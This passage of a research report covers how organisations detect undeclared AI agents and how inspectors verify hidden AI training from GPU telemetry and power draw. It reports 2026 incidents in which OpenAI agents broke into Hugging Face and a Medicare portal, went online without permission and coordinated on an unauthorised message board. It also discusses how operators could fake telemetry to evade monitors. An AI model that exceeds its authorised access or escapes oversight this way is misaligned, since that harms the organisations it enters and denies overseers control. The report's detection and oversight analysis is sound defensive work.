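Suppose an employee asks an agent on a laptop to compare three suppliers. The agent reads old contracts stored there, opens the suppliers' websites in a browser where the employee is already signed in, and hands the price calculations to a second agent on a cloud service. An hour after the employee shuts the laptop, the second agent saves a report to a shared drive.

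An agent works in a loop that turns one request into dozens of model calls. Its tools produce most of the other traces, such as opened files and visited pages. These traces may look ordinary because the agent works with the employee's permissions. Canale and Soulis quote a warning in the MCP documentation that a local server "runs with your user account permissions". When the agent visits three suppliers' websites, the suppliers' logs therefore show three visits by the employee.

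CrowdStrike, a security company that sells a product for tracing agents, describes their behaviour as "indistinguishable from legitimate user activity". That is true of the suppliers' logs in this example but less true on the laptop, where a process log could show that the agent's program opened the contracts rather than a document viewer.

The second agent is harder to trace. Because it ran in the cloud, an investigator would need the cloud service's log and a way to match it to the laptop's log, such as a job number that appears in both. If it had run inside the first agent's process instead, a list of running programs would have shown the two agents as one program, and the extra model calls would have been the main hint of a second agent.

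Discovery products cover cloud-hosted agents unevenly. Microsoft says that Defender can find agents built on its own cloud platforms, on Amazon's Bedrock and on Google's Vertex AI. CrowdStrike lists discovery across cloud workloads and managed AI platforms as "coming soon". Both would probably miss an agent on an employee's personal cloud account.

### Which evidence gains and which loses

An agent is usually easier to notice than a single model call because it does more, but establishing who was responsible for its actions is often harder.

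| Evidence | Stronger for an agent because | Weaker for an agent because |
|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses | A long task makes many calls, so a log is likelier to contain one | The agent's tools contact other sites, and those connections resemble the user's own |
| Packet sizes and timing | Model replies alternate with pauses while tools run | Several sub-agents may call models at once, which mixes their patterns |
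| Keys and permissions | Permissions show what the agent could reach | Records may carry only the user's name |
| Bills of materials | A list of tools would show what the product can do | The agent can install components after the supplier has written the list |
| Source code | A scanner may find the loop and the tools | The model chooses the actions while the program runs |
| Behaviour on the computer | Shells, changed files and MCP settings add traces | Work in the cloud leaves no trace on the laptop |

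Bills of materials probably lose the most value. A supplier's list can be accurate on the day of delivery and wrong about the customer's machine a day later because the agent has added an MCP server. Source code keeps more of its value, because a reviewer who finds a tool for running shell commands knows that the program could run almost anything, even though the commands are not in the code.

The multi-agent experiments described earlier suggest that traffic analysis could sometimes identify a team's task, though under easier conditions than a company would face.

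### What counts as one agent

A company needs a rule for counting agents before it can say how many undeclared ones it has. Microsoft Defender counts one agent per combination of user, device and agent type, so a person who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one device has one agent. Running it on a second computer adds another. For the products on its separate shadow AI page, Microsoft gives the numbers of devices and users.

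In a hypothetical team of ten developers, each has two computers, with OpenCode and Claude Desktop installed on both. Each developer currently has three OpenCode sessions open on one computer, and each session has started two sub-agents. Nobody has Claude Desktop open.

| What the company counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Products | 2 |
| Users | 10 |
| Combinations of user, device and agent type | 40 |
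| Open sessions | 30 |
| Open sessions and their sub-agents | 90 |

All five numbers are correct. By tonight the last two could be zero, while the others will not have changed.

The choice matters for one striking figure published this year. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a Fortune 500 company turned on CrowdStrike's agent discovery in August and found 18,000 agents active on its computers, though it had approved only 300. The 18,000 included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Kiro. CrowdStrike's president opened a conference keynote with the comparison.

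The difference of 17,700 is the number of unapproved agents only if both figures count the same thing. CrowdStrike describes its controls as a way to permit or forbid agent types, but 300 is unlikely to be a number of types, since the catalog that Canale and Soulis maintain recognises only 39 tools. If the 300 were employees with permission to use a coding agent, many of the 17,700 could be copies of the same products on other people's machines. If they were entries in a register, managers may have approved many of the others without registering them. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike would not say how many of the 17,700 were shadow AI.

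CrowdStrike also told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research that it did not name. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, but a Fortune 500 company normally has thousands. It seems more likely that the two figures use different definitions than that this customer had far fewer agents than usual. The customer's result is still good evidence that its records were badly incomplete, but not that it had 60 times as many agents as it had approved.

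Counts of agents in a single incident vary just as much. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents attacked the site directly, when people had previously assumed one or two. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board, each from its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). Hugging Face, which could not look inside OpenAI's sandboxes, described a single "autonomous AI agent system".

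A company can reasonably count users and products when deciding whom to give permission to. But to stop an agent, it needs a list of everything the agent has running, including sub-agents, because closing one session may leave the others running.

### A model of how agents multiply

Agents can also create software that nobody has approved. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show when this would get out of hand. The model counts artifacts, such as scripts, automations, packages and MCP servers, which need not be agents themselves:

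X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The month |
| X(t) | The number of unapproved artifacts in month t |
| A(t) | The number of employees who use an unapproved agent in month t |
| ρ | New artifacts per month for each of those employees |
| δ | The share of artifacts that disappears each month, because the company removes them or people abandon them |
| φ | The share of artifacts that are agentic, meaning that they can create further artifacts |
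| σ | New artifacts per month from each agentic artifact, with no person involved |

For every existing artifact, the company loses δ and gains σφ each month. The stock therefore keeps growing if σφ is at least as large as δ. If σφ is smaller and A stays constant, the stock settles at ρA/(δ − σφ).

Canale and Soulis illustrate this with ρ = 0.5 and σφ = 0.10. If every employee uses an unapproved agent from the first month and the company starts with no artifacts, the number of artifacts per employee changes as follows.

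| Months | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 24 | 22.3 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 176.8 | 9.5 |
| Long run | Keeps growing | Settles at 10 |

The existing stock grows by 5% a month when δ is 0.05, even before anyone's agent adds to it, but shrinks by 5% a month when δ is 0.15, and new artifacts eventually only replace the losses. After a year the two companies differ by less than a factor of two, so a single year's figures might not show whether a company's stock will keep growing or level off. Even the company whose stock levels off ends up with ten times as many artifacts per employee as in Canale and Soulis's example without agents.

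Detection alone does not change any of these rates, but a company can deliberately remove only what it has found. If people abandon 5% of artifacts a month, the company in this example has to find and remove another 10% each month to reach a δ of 0.15. It could also offer approved alternatives, which would lower A, or restrict what programs may install, which would lower ρ and σ.

The values are illustrations. Canale and Soulis write that the parameters are not known, and that they know of no measurement of σ. They cite some indirect evidence that ρ is substantial: a count of more than one million pull requests from GitHub's coding agent in its first five months, and a McKinsey survey in which nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy a software product because it could build one with coding agents. Neither figure gives a monthly rate per employee. They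 also cite a rise from 27% to 65% in the share of MCP use that goes to tools that change something rather than only read or analyse. This shows that agents act more often, but not that what they leave behind creates anything further.

Rough estimates would not help much near the threshold. With σφ at 0.10, the stock settles at 50 per employee if δ is 0.11 and at 25 if δ is 0.12, so an error of one percentage point can double the predicted stock. δ is also hard to estimate, since a company cannot easily count abandoned scripts it never knew about. The model puts no upper limit on the stock, while a real company would run out of useful tasks, computing budget or attention. The model is most useful as an argument about which rates matter. σ is the one to measure first, because if it is close to zero, the stock cannot grow without limit in a company of fixed size.

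### Registries, agent accounts and signed requests

An organisation can have agents identify themselves instead of searching for them. A registry lists agents and details such as their owners. An agent account gives an agent its own credentials, so that logs can distinguish the agent's actions from its user's and an administrator can cut off the agent without locking out the user. On 1 May, Microsoft (2026) released Agent 365, a product for managing agents, and announced a preview that covers agents with their own credentials and permissions.

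CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, argued for such accounts at the CrowdStrike conference. Columbus reports him saying that identity systems have long had categories for humans and computers and now need a third, and that an agent's scope "should never be more than the individual that is operating it". A separate account makes that limit easier to enforce and to tighten, for example by denying an agent that only reads a calendar its user's right to delete files.

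Signed requests extend the idea to the open web. The agent's operator publishes one key of a cryptographic pair and keeps the other private. The agent signs parts of each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. The IETF standardised a general method for this, HTTP Message Signatures, in 2024. Ordinary web requests already carry a label naming the software that sent them, but anyone can copy that label. A valid signature shows that the sender had the private key, but not whether a model chose the action or on whose behalf.

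Registration doesn't necessarily show that anyone approved an agent either. In the conference demonstration, CrowdStrike's software found an engineer's agent and automatically registered it with an identity service. This gives investigators a record they would otherwise lack. But if a company defined shadow agents as unregistered ones, as Microsoft's network service does, automatic registration would bring the count close to zero even if no one had approved any of the agents.

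The main objection to all three schemes is that they identify only agents whose operators take part:

1. An agent has a registration, an account or a signature only if someone arranges it.
2. Nobody arranges it for an agent that its operator does not know about or wants to keep quiet.
3. The schemes therefore leave out many of the agents that a search for undeclared AI is meant to find.

A registry can map only the agents in it, so the "complete map of connections among agents and users" that Microsoft promised in an undated announcement of Agent 365 also requires finding any unregistered agents. Microsoft's May release therefore came with a preview of tools for discovering local and cloud agents that aren't registered.

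Supporters can reply that an organisation can refuse unregistered agents without identifying them. If enough services did so, operators would have a strong reason to register. SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* describes this approach on company computers, where administrators list the approved agents and the software blocks the rest.

How well a system can block undeclared agents depends on what else arrives without identification. A payroll server that accepts only known programs can refuse every other caller without determining whether it is an agent. On a laptop, the security software must recognise a program as an agent before blocking it. CrowdStrike's description says its control covers only supported agent types, which would exclude an analyst's forty-line script. Blocking is hardest for a public website because its human visitors do not sign their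 requests. The site would have to distinguish unidentified agents from unidentified people, or make everyone log in to read public information. Even with a login requirement, an agent using a person's account would present valid credentials.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered outside systems without permission. In the cases traced to OpenAI, the agents were in internal training or testing, so their model calls took place on OpenAI's side. The organisations whose systems they entered could not have found those calls with a catalog of AI services, a traffic classifier or a search for API keys, and could have detected the agents only by their actions.

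| Activity | Who noticed | Evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face | Linked security signals | At most about 5 days |
| The same intrusion | OpenAI | An alert about its own systems | 9 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI | A review of past runs | At most 54 days |
| The same access | Services Australia | An email from OpenAI | 84 days |
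| Activity on urlquery.net, from 6 March | Outside researchers | Public records | 201 days until publication |

Hugging Face was the quickest. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. It uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the break-in. Its staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The speed and number of the actions, spread over many short-lived sandboxes, pointed to an autonomous system. But Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

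OpenAI had the records that could answer this question, but made the connection later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert flagged unusual use of credentials in OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and without that activity investigators might have taken longer to find the link. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* similarly reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained.

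An earlier chance came in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. About eight weeks passed between the first observation and the link to Hugging Face. More sensors would not have shortened that delay, because someone had already seen the activity.

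The Medicare case came to light because of the Hugging Face case. An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

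The timeline shows no alarm at the agency between the breach and the email, though documents about the response might not mention one. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the review after the Hugging Face incident and waited to tell the government because it wanted to give a full account. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. The agency's staff read about the breach 84 days after it happened. Finding the breach took up to 54 of those days, and getting the news to the staff took at least 30.

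OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review. That is plausible, but it is easier to recognise behaviour after investigating it. The company improved one of its monitors specifically to detect the behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, which does not show how well that monitor would catch something new.

Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 agent posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's public edit history. Anyone watching the site would have noticed the jump in activity, but the researchers published their report in September, more than two months after the posts had largely stopped.

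Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched the records of a public service that checks web addresses. They found agent activity going back to 6 March, weaker signs of it from November 2025, and three attempts to break into providers of public data, none of which appears to have succeeded. They linked two of the attempts to agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. Another company's agents could share some of those features if they had similar tasks, so the match is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own logs would be. The public records are also incomplete, and Cable and colleagues could not rule out successful attempts in private scans or through other services.

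## What an alarm proves and what silence proves

Like Cable and colleagues, a company searching for undeclared AI cannot be sure what it missed. How far it can trust its alarms depends partly on how rare model calls are in its traffic.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a company's network carries a million connections in a week, and 1,000 of them are model calls. The company's detector has 98% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

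| | Connections | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1,000 | 980 |
| Everything else | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,970 |

Only 980 of the 10,970 alarms are correct, so precision is about 9%. Perfect recall would barely change this, but a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise precision to about 50%.

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson found no experiments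 on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds that an alarm is correct = odds before the alarm × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

In the company's case this is 1/999 × 98, or roughly 1 to 10. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, uses this relationship to show when at least half of a detector's alarms will be correct. If 1% of cases are real, the detector must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a real case as any other case. If one connection in a thousand is a model call, it must be at least 999 times as likely to flag a model call as any other connection.

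Precision also depends on which harmless cases the detector encounters. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents that attackers had hijacked. One detector ranked a hijacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time, but when 2% of runs were hijacked, it raised about 12 false alarms for every correct one, a precision of 7.6%. Precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all were difficult.

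### Grouping and checking alarms

Counting alarms by connection can overstate analysts' workload, because they usually investigate programs. If one software updater caused most of the 9,990 false alarms, an analyst could dismiss those together. Similarly, GitHub could group many of its 20,000 alerts because five repositories produced about 18,000 of them. But grouping can also reduce precision. If the 980 correct alarms came from five programs and the false ones from 200 others, only 5 of the 205 flagged programs, about 2%, would contact a model.

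A second check can help much more. If it also had 98% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it would keep about 960 of the correct alarms and 100 of the false ones, raising precision to 91%. This works only if the two checks' errors are unrelated. An installer that receives data in a pattern like a streamed reply and then opens a shell could cause false alarms in both a traffic classifier and a search for shells.

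A correct alarm shows that a program called a model, but not whether the call was declared. If approved programs made 900 of the 1,000 calls and the company filtered out the alarms from those calls, 98 of the remaining 10,088 alarms, about 1%, would come from undeclared calls.

### What a small test leaves open

These calculations assume that the company knows its detector's false-positive rate. In the laptop test, Canale and Soulis's detector raised no alarm on nine harmless programs, which might suggest a rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the nine results are independent, the chance of no alarms is (1 − p)⁹. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

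p = 1 − 0.025^(1/9) ≈ 0.34

The result is therefore compatible with a false-positive rate as high as about 34%. By the same method, finding 12 out of 12 agents is compatible with recall as low as 74%, the lower limit that Canale and Soulis report.

The 34% limit counts each of the nine programs once, although each was tested five times. Counting the repetitions as 45 separate programs would lower the limit to 8%, but repeating the test tells the company nothing about a tenth program. The limit should arguably be higher than 34%, because Canale and Soulis had corrected the detector after it wrongly flagged one of the nine. Excluding that program raises the limit to 37%. The calculation also treats the programs as a random sample of harmless software, although the researchers chose them.

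The next table shows what a larger test could establish. Its last column applies the highest compatible rate to the million connections, again assuming 98% recall.

| Harmless cases tested, with no false alarms | Highest compatible false-positive rate | Precision at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 73% |

A vendor that tests 100 harmless connections without a false alarm has therefore not shown that its product would be usable on this network. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026), a study of recognising websites from encrypted traffic, allows for this problem by correcting precision with a confidence interval whenever a classifier has raised fewer than ten false alarms. That correction would have lowered the 100% precision that McDonald and Bar Or projected, apparently from tests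 with no false alarms.

### What silence proves

In the million-connection example, the detector raises no alarm on 989,030 connections, and only 20 of those are model calls. Its silence is correct 99.998% of the time, which Axelsson describes as the base-rate fallacy in reverse. This figure is high mostly because model calls are rare; the silence of a detector that was switched off would still be correct for 99.9% of connections.

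A company usually wants to know something else, such as whether a particular laptop has an undeclared agent. Silence is evidence against an agent only if an agent would make an alarm more likely. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a laptop is running one. Suppose also that the detector never raises false alarms and that each scan finds an agent 38% of the time, as in the experiment with random scans of an intermittent agent. One silent scan lowers the chance to about 13%, and eight independent ones lower it to under 1%. But if the agent would use a relay missing from the catalog, the scans would be silent whether or not it was there, and the chance would stay at 20% however often the company scanned.

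Ecologists have a similar problem when they visit a site and don't see a species. They estimate the chance of detecting the species separately from the chance that it lives there, as *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of registers of rooftop solar panels, explains. A company can estimate its own chance of detecting an undeclared agent by comparing two searches or by planting agents of its own.

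### Estimating what two searches missed

Suppose one method finds 300 agents in a company, another finds 200, and 120 appear on both lists. The first method found 60% of the agents on the second list. If it found the same share of all the company's agents, the company has 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500 agents.

| | Found by the second method | Missed by the second method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the first method | 120 | 180 | 300 |
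| Missed by the first method | 80 | 120 (estimated) | 200 (estimated) |
| Total | 200 | 300 (estimated) | 500 (estimated) |

The two methods found 380 different agents, and both missed about 120 more, for an estimated total of 500. Robbes and colleagues used the same calculation, which ecologists call capture–recapture, for coding agents on GitHub. With different random samples, the company's estimate of the total would typically vary between about 456 and 542, but that range does not allow for mistakes in the assumptions.

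The most important assumption is independence: finding an agent by one method must not make it more or less likely that the other will find it. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, express this with an odds ratio α, which compares the odds that the second method finds an agent when the first has found it and when the first has missed it:

number missed by both = α × 180 × 80 ÷ 120

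Independence means that α is 1. If α were 3, both methods would have missed the same 360 agents, and the company would have 740 in total. If α were 0.5, both would have missed the same 60. The company cannot tell from the two lists alone which value is right.

Two searches for AI will often miss the same things. A network search and a laptop scan that use the same catalog would both overlook a relay that the catalog doesn't list. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured shared misses in tools that detect AI-written text. One tool missed 36% of the texts that another tool from the same developer had missed, but only 4% of the texts that the other tool had caught. If a company uses the overlap between searches to estimate how much AI it has, shared blind spots make the estimate too low. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026)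 describes a 1998 case in which researchers estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines. A later analysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find gave a figure about 2.5 times as large.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If an agent stops running between the two searches, the second search will appear to have missed it. Analysts may also fail to notice that an address in a network log and a program on a laptop belong to the same agent. If they overlooked 20 of the 120 matches, the estimate would rise from 500 to 600.

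The estimate leaves out agents that neither method can detect. If the company had another 300 agents in virtual machines that both methods ignore, the lists and their overlap would be the same, and the estimate would still be 500. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports a real example of this gap. Nine scanners searched web applications for exposed passwords and keys, and 27 of the 194 known credentials appeared in none of their results. The researchers found those 27 only by manual analysis, and could not count any that they also missed.

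Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to decide whether to inspect a document again, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Two or more people look for faults separately, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many faults remain. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on inspections of real requirements documents. The method tended to underestimate the number of faults and was rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors.

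El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about using two inspectors, at least for deciding whether to inspect again. In their simulations, one version of the method led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting a second time. A company that has run two searches should probably also use the resulting estimate to decide whether to search again. An estimate of 120 missed agents is a good reason to try a third method, but it isn't reliable enough to give the board as a count.

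### Planted test agents

A company can also run a harmless agent of its own to check whether the detector reports it, a test experimenters call a positive control. If nobody receives an alarm, something has failed, perhaps the detector, its catalog or the system that forwards its reports. If the alarm does arrive, silence elsewhere is stronger evidence that no undeclared agents are running there.

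Canale and Soulis have published the test agents from their study, so others can reuse them. The agents contact real model services with invalid keys, so they leave network traces without sending company data to a model or incurring charges. The researchers recommend repeating such a test for each new Windows version because their detector relies on features of the DNS cache that Microsoft does not document.

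The developers had already seen how easy it is to misread a silent detector. An early version found almost nothing in the DNS cache, and they assumed it needed administrator rights. It still found nothing when an administrator ran it, and they discovered that it was looking up entries the wrong way.

Planting agents measures a detector's recall only for agents like the planted ones. If the detector finds all of 20 planted Python scripts, its recall for such scripts could still be as low as 83%, and the result is little evidence of how well it finds local models or short-lived programs. A company should plant several kinds of agent, on different laptops and at irregular times, and record them so that nobody counts them as undeclared. If the analysts don't know about the test in advance, it also shows whether anyone responds to the alarm.

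### Reporting what a search could not see

Canale and Soulis argue that every report should list what the detector could not observe, so that nobody mistakes a lack of findings for proof that no agents are present. Their detector sends a summary after each scan, and they suggest treating more than a day without a summary from a laptop as a warning sign. Here is an invented result for 1,000 laptops.

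| Result of the scan | Laptops | What the company can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, no finding | 910 | No agent detected by these methods |
| Incomplete, no finding | 50 | No agent detected, but other users' programs not checked |
| No summary received | 40 | Nothing |

This table does not justify the summary "No undeclared agents on 1,000 laptops." The 910 complete scans also need a note that they did not cover virtual machines or unlisted relays. Someone should test that note, because coverage notes can be wrong, as the researchers' mistake about administrator rights shows.

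### The claim that security teams see a third

Snyk, which sells tools for finding AI in organisations, estimates that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI. Calculating that share requires knowing both how much AI the teams had found and how much there was. *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) bases the estimate on scans of Snyk customers' code, and its methodology note mentions no comparison with lists that security teams kept.

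Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports results from Snyk's scanner across 3,044 customer accounts and about 1.39 million repositories. The scanner found an average of 0.241 AI components per repository, including models, agent frameworks, MCP servers and datasets. Models averaged 0.080 per repository, or about 33% of the components found.

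The "third" is therefore the share of detected components that are models. It would be the share that security teams see only if every team listed all its models and nothing else. The total leaves out anything Snyk's scanner missed and AI that never appears in a repository. Many of the other components may also be libraries that support an approved model, which a company would hardly count as separate cases of undeclared AI.

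Snyk's earlier study suggests that the ratio depends more on how developers build AI software than on what their security teams know. *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) reported 0.24 models and 0.68 components per repository, from a smaller group of customers. Both averages were about three times as high as in the later study, but models made up almost the same share of components, 35%. A typical AI program may use about two other components for each model.

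Another vendor did compare expectations with findings. According to SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act*, research by Malwarebytes' ThreatDown found that 74% of organisations were running more AI tools than they expected. Among those that expected five or fewer, 30% found at least 16. This is better evidence that organisations underestimate their AI use, but the expected numbers were guesses rather than inventories, and the counts omit any tools that the search missed.

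A company could estimate what share of its AI agents are in its inventory by comparing the inventory with the results of a separate search. If the search finds 240 agents and 80 of them are in the inventory, the inventory covers a third of the agents found. That is a fair estimate for the whole company only if the search is equally likely to find listed and unlisted agents. If the search mostly finds well-known products, which are also the most likely to be listed, the true share is lower.

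## What power draw and chip telemetry reveal about AI work

A company can check its inventory by searching its own laptops and networks again, but an inspector in someone else's datacentre has much less access. Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the training of large AI models. To enforce them, inspectors would need to check what an operator's chips were doing. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. An operator can leave a run out of such a report, just as a supplier can leave a model out of a bill of materials. Measurements of the chips' power use and other activity might reveal the missing run.

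Training changes a model's weights, while inference runs the finished model to produce output. Every model call is therefore inference, but the main studies of power draw and chip telemetry are all about detecting training.

### Why training leaves a different trace

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. To train a language model, a GPU repeats the same step many times. In the forward pass, it runs a batch of text through the model and measures the error in the model's predictions. In the backward pass, it calculates how each weight contributed to that error. It then updates the weights. Inference needs only forward passes.

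The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as running inference on it. Rahman and Tajdari consider this a physical constraint that no disguise can remove. But an inspector can rarely use the ratio directly, because a power meter does not show how much text a chip has processed, and running inference on three times as much text could use the same energy as training. They also found that 101 of 286 non-training set-ups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training, and concluded that a detector has to follow the readings over time.

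The weight update is easier to recognise. It mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, leaving the chip's arithmetic units with less to do, so the current briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update distinguished training more clearly than the other parts of the step. Inference has no update, but its power use changes too. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes rapid shifts between reading a prompt (which needs a lot of computation), generating tokens (which uses less power) and idling. The timing of these shifts depends on when users send requests.

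The power draw of large training runs also rises and falls in a regular pattern, because thousands of GPUs compute at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power of an NVIDIA H100 GPU falls by about 80% within milliseconds during such a pause, and the draw of a run on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Inference servers are less likely to peak together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud datacentres in which training left only about 3% of the power capacity spare at its peaks, compared with 21% for inference.

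Such rhythms can reach the electricity grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year-long record from the US utility Dominion in which demand rose and fell about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first suspected an unstable grid, but further analysis traced the pattern to datacentre workloads. The record does not show that those workloads were AI training runs.

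Non-AI workloads don't share a single pattern of chip activity. A cryptocurrency miner may keep a chip steadily busy, while a scientific program that alternates between calculating and waiting may look much like AI training.

### Readings from the chip and from outside it

NVIDIA's GPUs report telemetry (measurements of their own activity) through NVML, a software library. Rahman and Tajdari read nine values once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. Reading these values does not noticeably slow the chip and does not expose the model's weights or training data. Vercellino and colleagues give an error of about ±5% for the power reading.

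An accurate reading is of little use if the operator can change it before it reaches the inspector. A cloud company that rents out GPUs has less reason to worry about this, because it controls the software underneath its customers' programs. But an operator that owns the machines also controls the software that collects the readings, so it could send fake readings or replay old ones.

For such operators, Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on these protections:

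1. The monitoring program reads the values from a source that the operator cannot alter.
2. A key built into the hardware signs the readings, and the signature prevents old readings from passing as new.
3. The machine checks that nobody has replaced or modified the monitoring program.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the required tamper-resistant connections and verified monitoring software do not yet exist. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) tested timing and memory measurements for inspectors who trust neither the GPU nor its host computer. The measurements changed with real use of the chip, but Saleh K. presents them as a complement to future safeguards.

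An inspector can avoid relying on the operator's software by clamping a sensor around the power cable. The sensor can take millions of readings a second, but it measures only one quantity. The inspector needs physical access and a way to keep the operator from tampering with the sensor, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. The operator still chooses what the chip does, so it can try to disguise training as other work.

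Inspectors can check chip readings and outside readings against each other. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's reported power with a smart plug's measurement of the whole desktop computer during 49 runs. In ordinary work, each extra watt the GPU reported came with about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. The wall reading normally exceeded the GPU's by 68 to 80 watts during AI and scientific work, but by 180 to 230 watts in some disguised runs, a difference that an inspector with both readings could have noticed.

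Even a trustworthy power record is a poor measure of the amount of computing, because the energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the chip's voltage and other factors. Using measurements from NVIDIA A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case an inspector could not use a power record to rule out hidden work equal to the machine's full capacity at its declared type of arithmetic. Under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work, the maximum hidden work fell to 5.9% of that capacity.

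It may be easier to find out what kind of work a chip did. Rahman and Tajdari tested this with the chip's own readings, while Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe on one chip's power cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but gave the detector no examples of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a whole facility.

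| Study | Source of the readings | Readings per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The GPU's own telemetry | 1 | Nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs in one machine |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the power cable | About 10 million | One H200 GPU |
| Kimpson | Probe on the power cable | About 200,000 | One H200 GPU |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power meter for a facility | 20 | Simulated |

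### Classifiers that learn from examples of training

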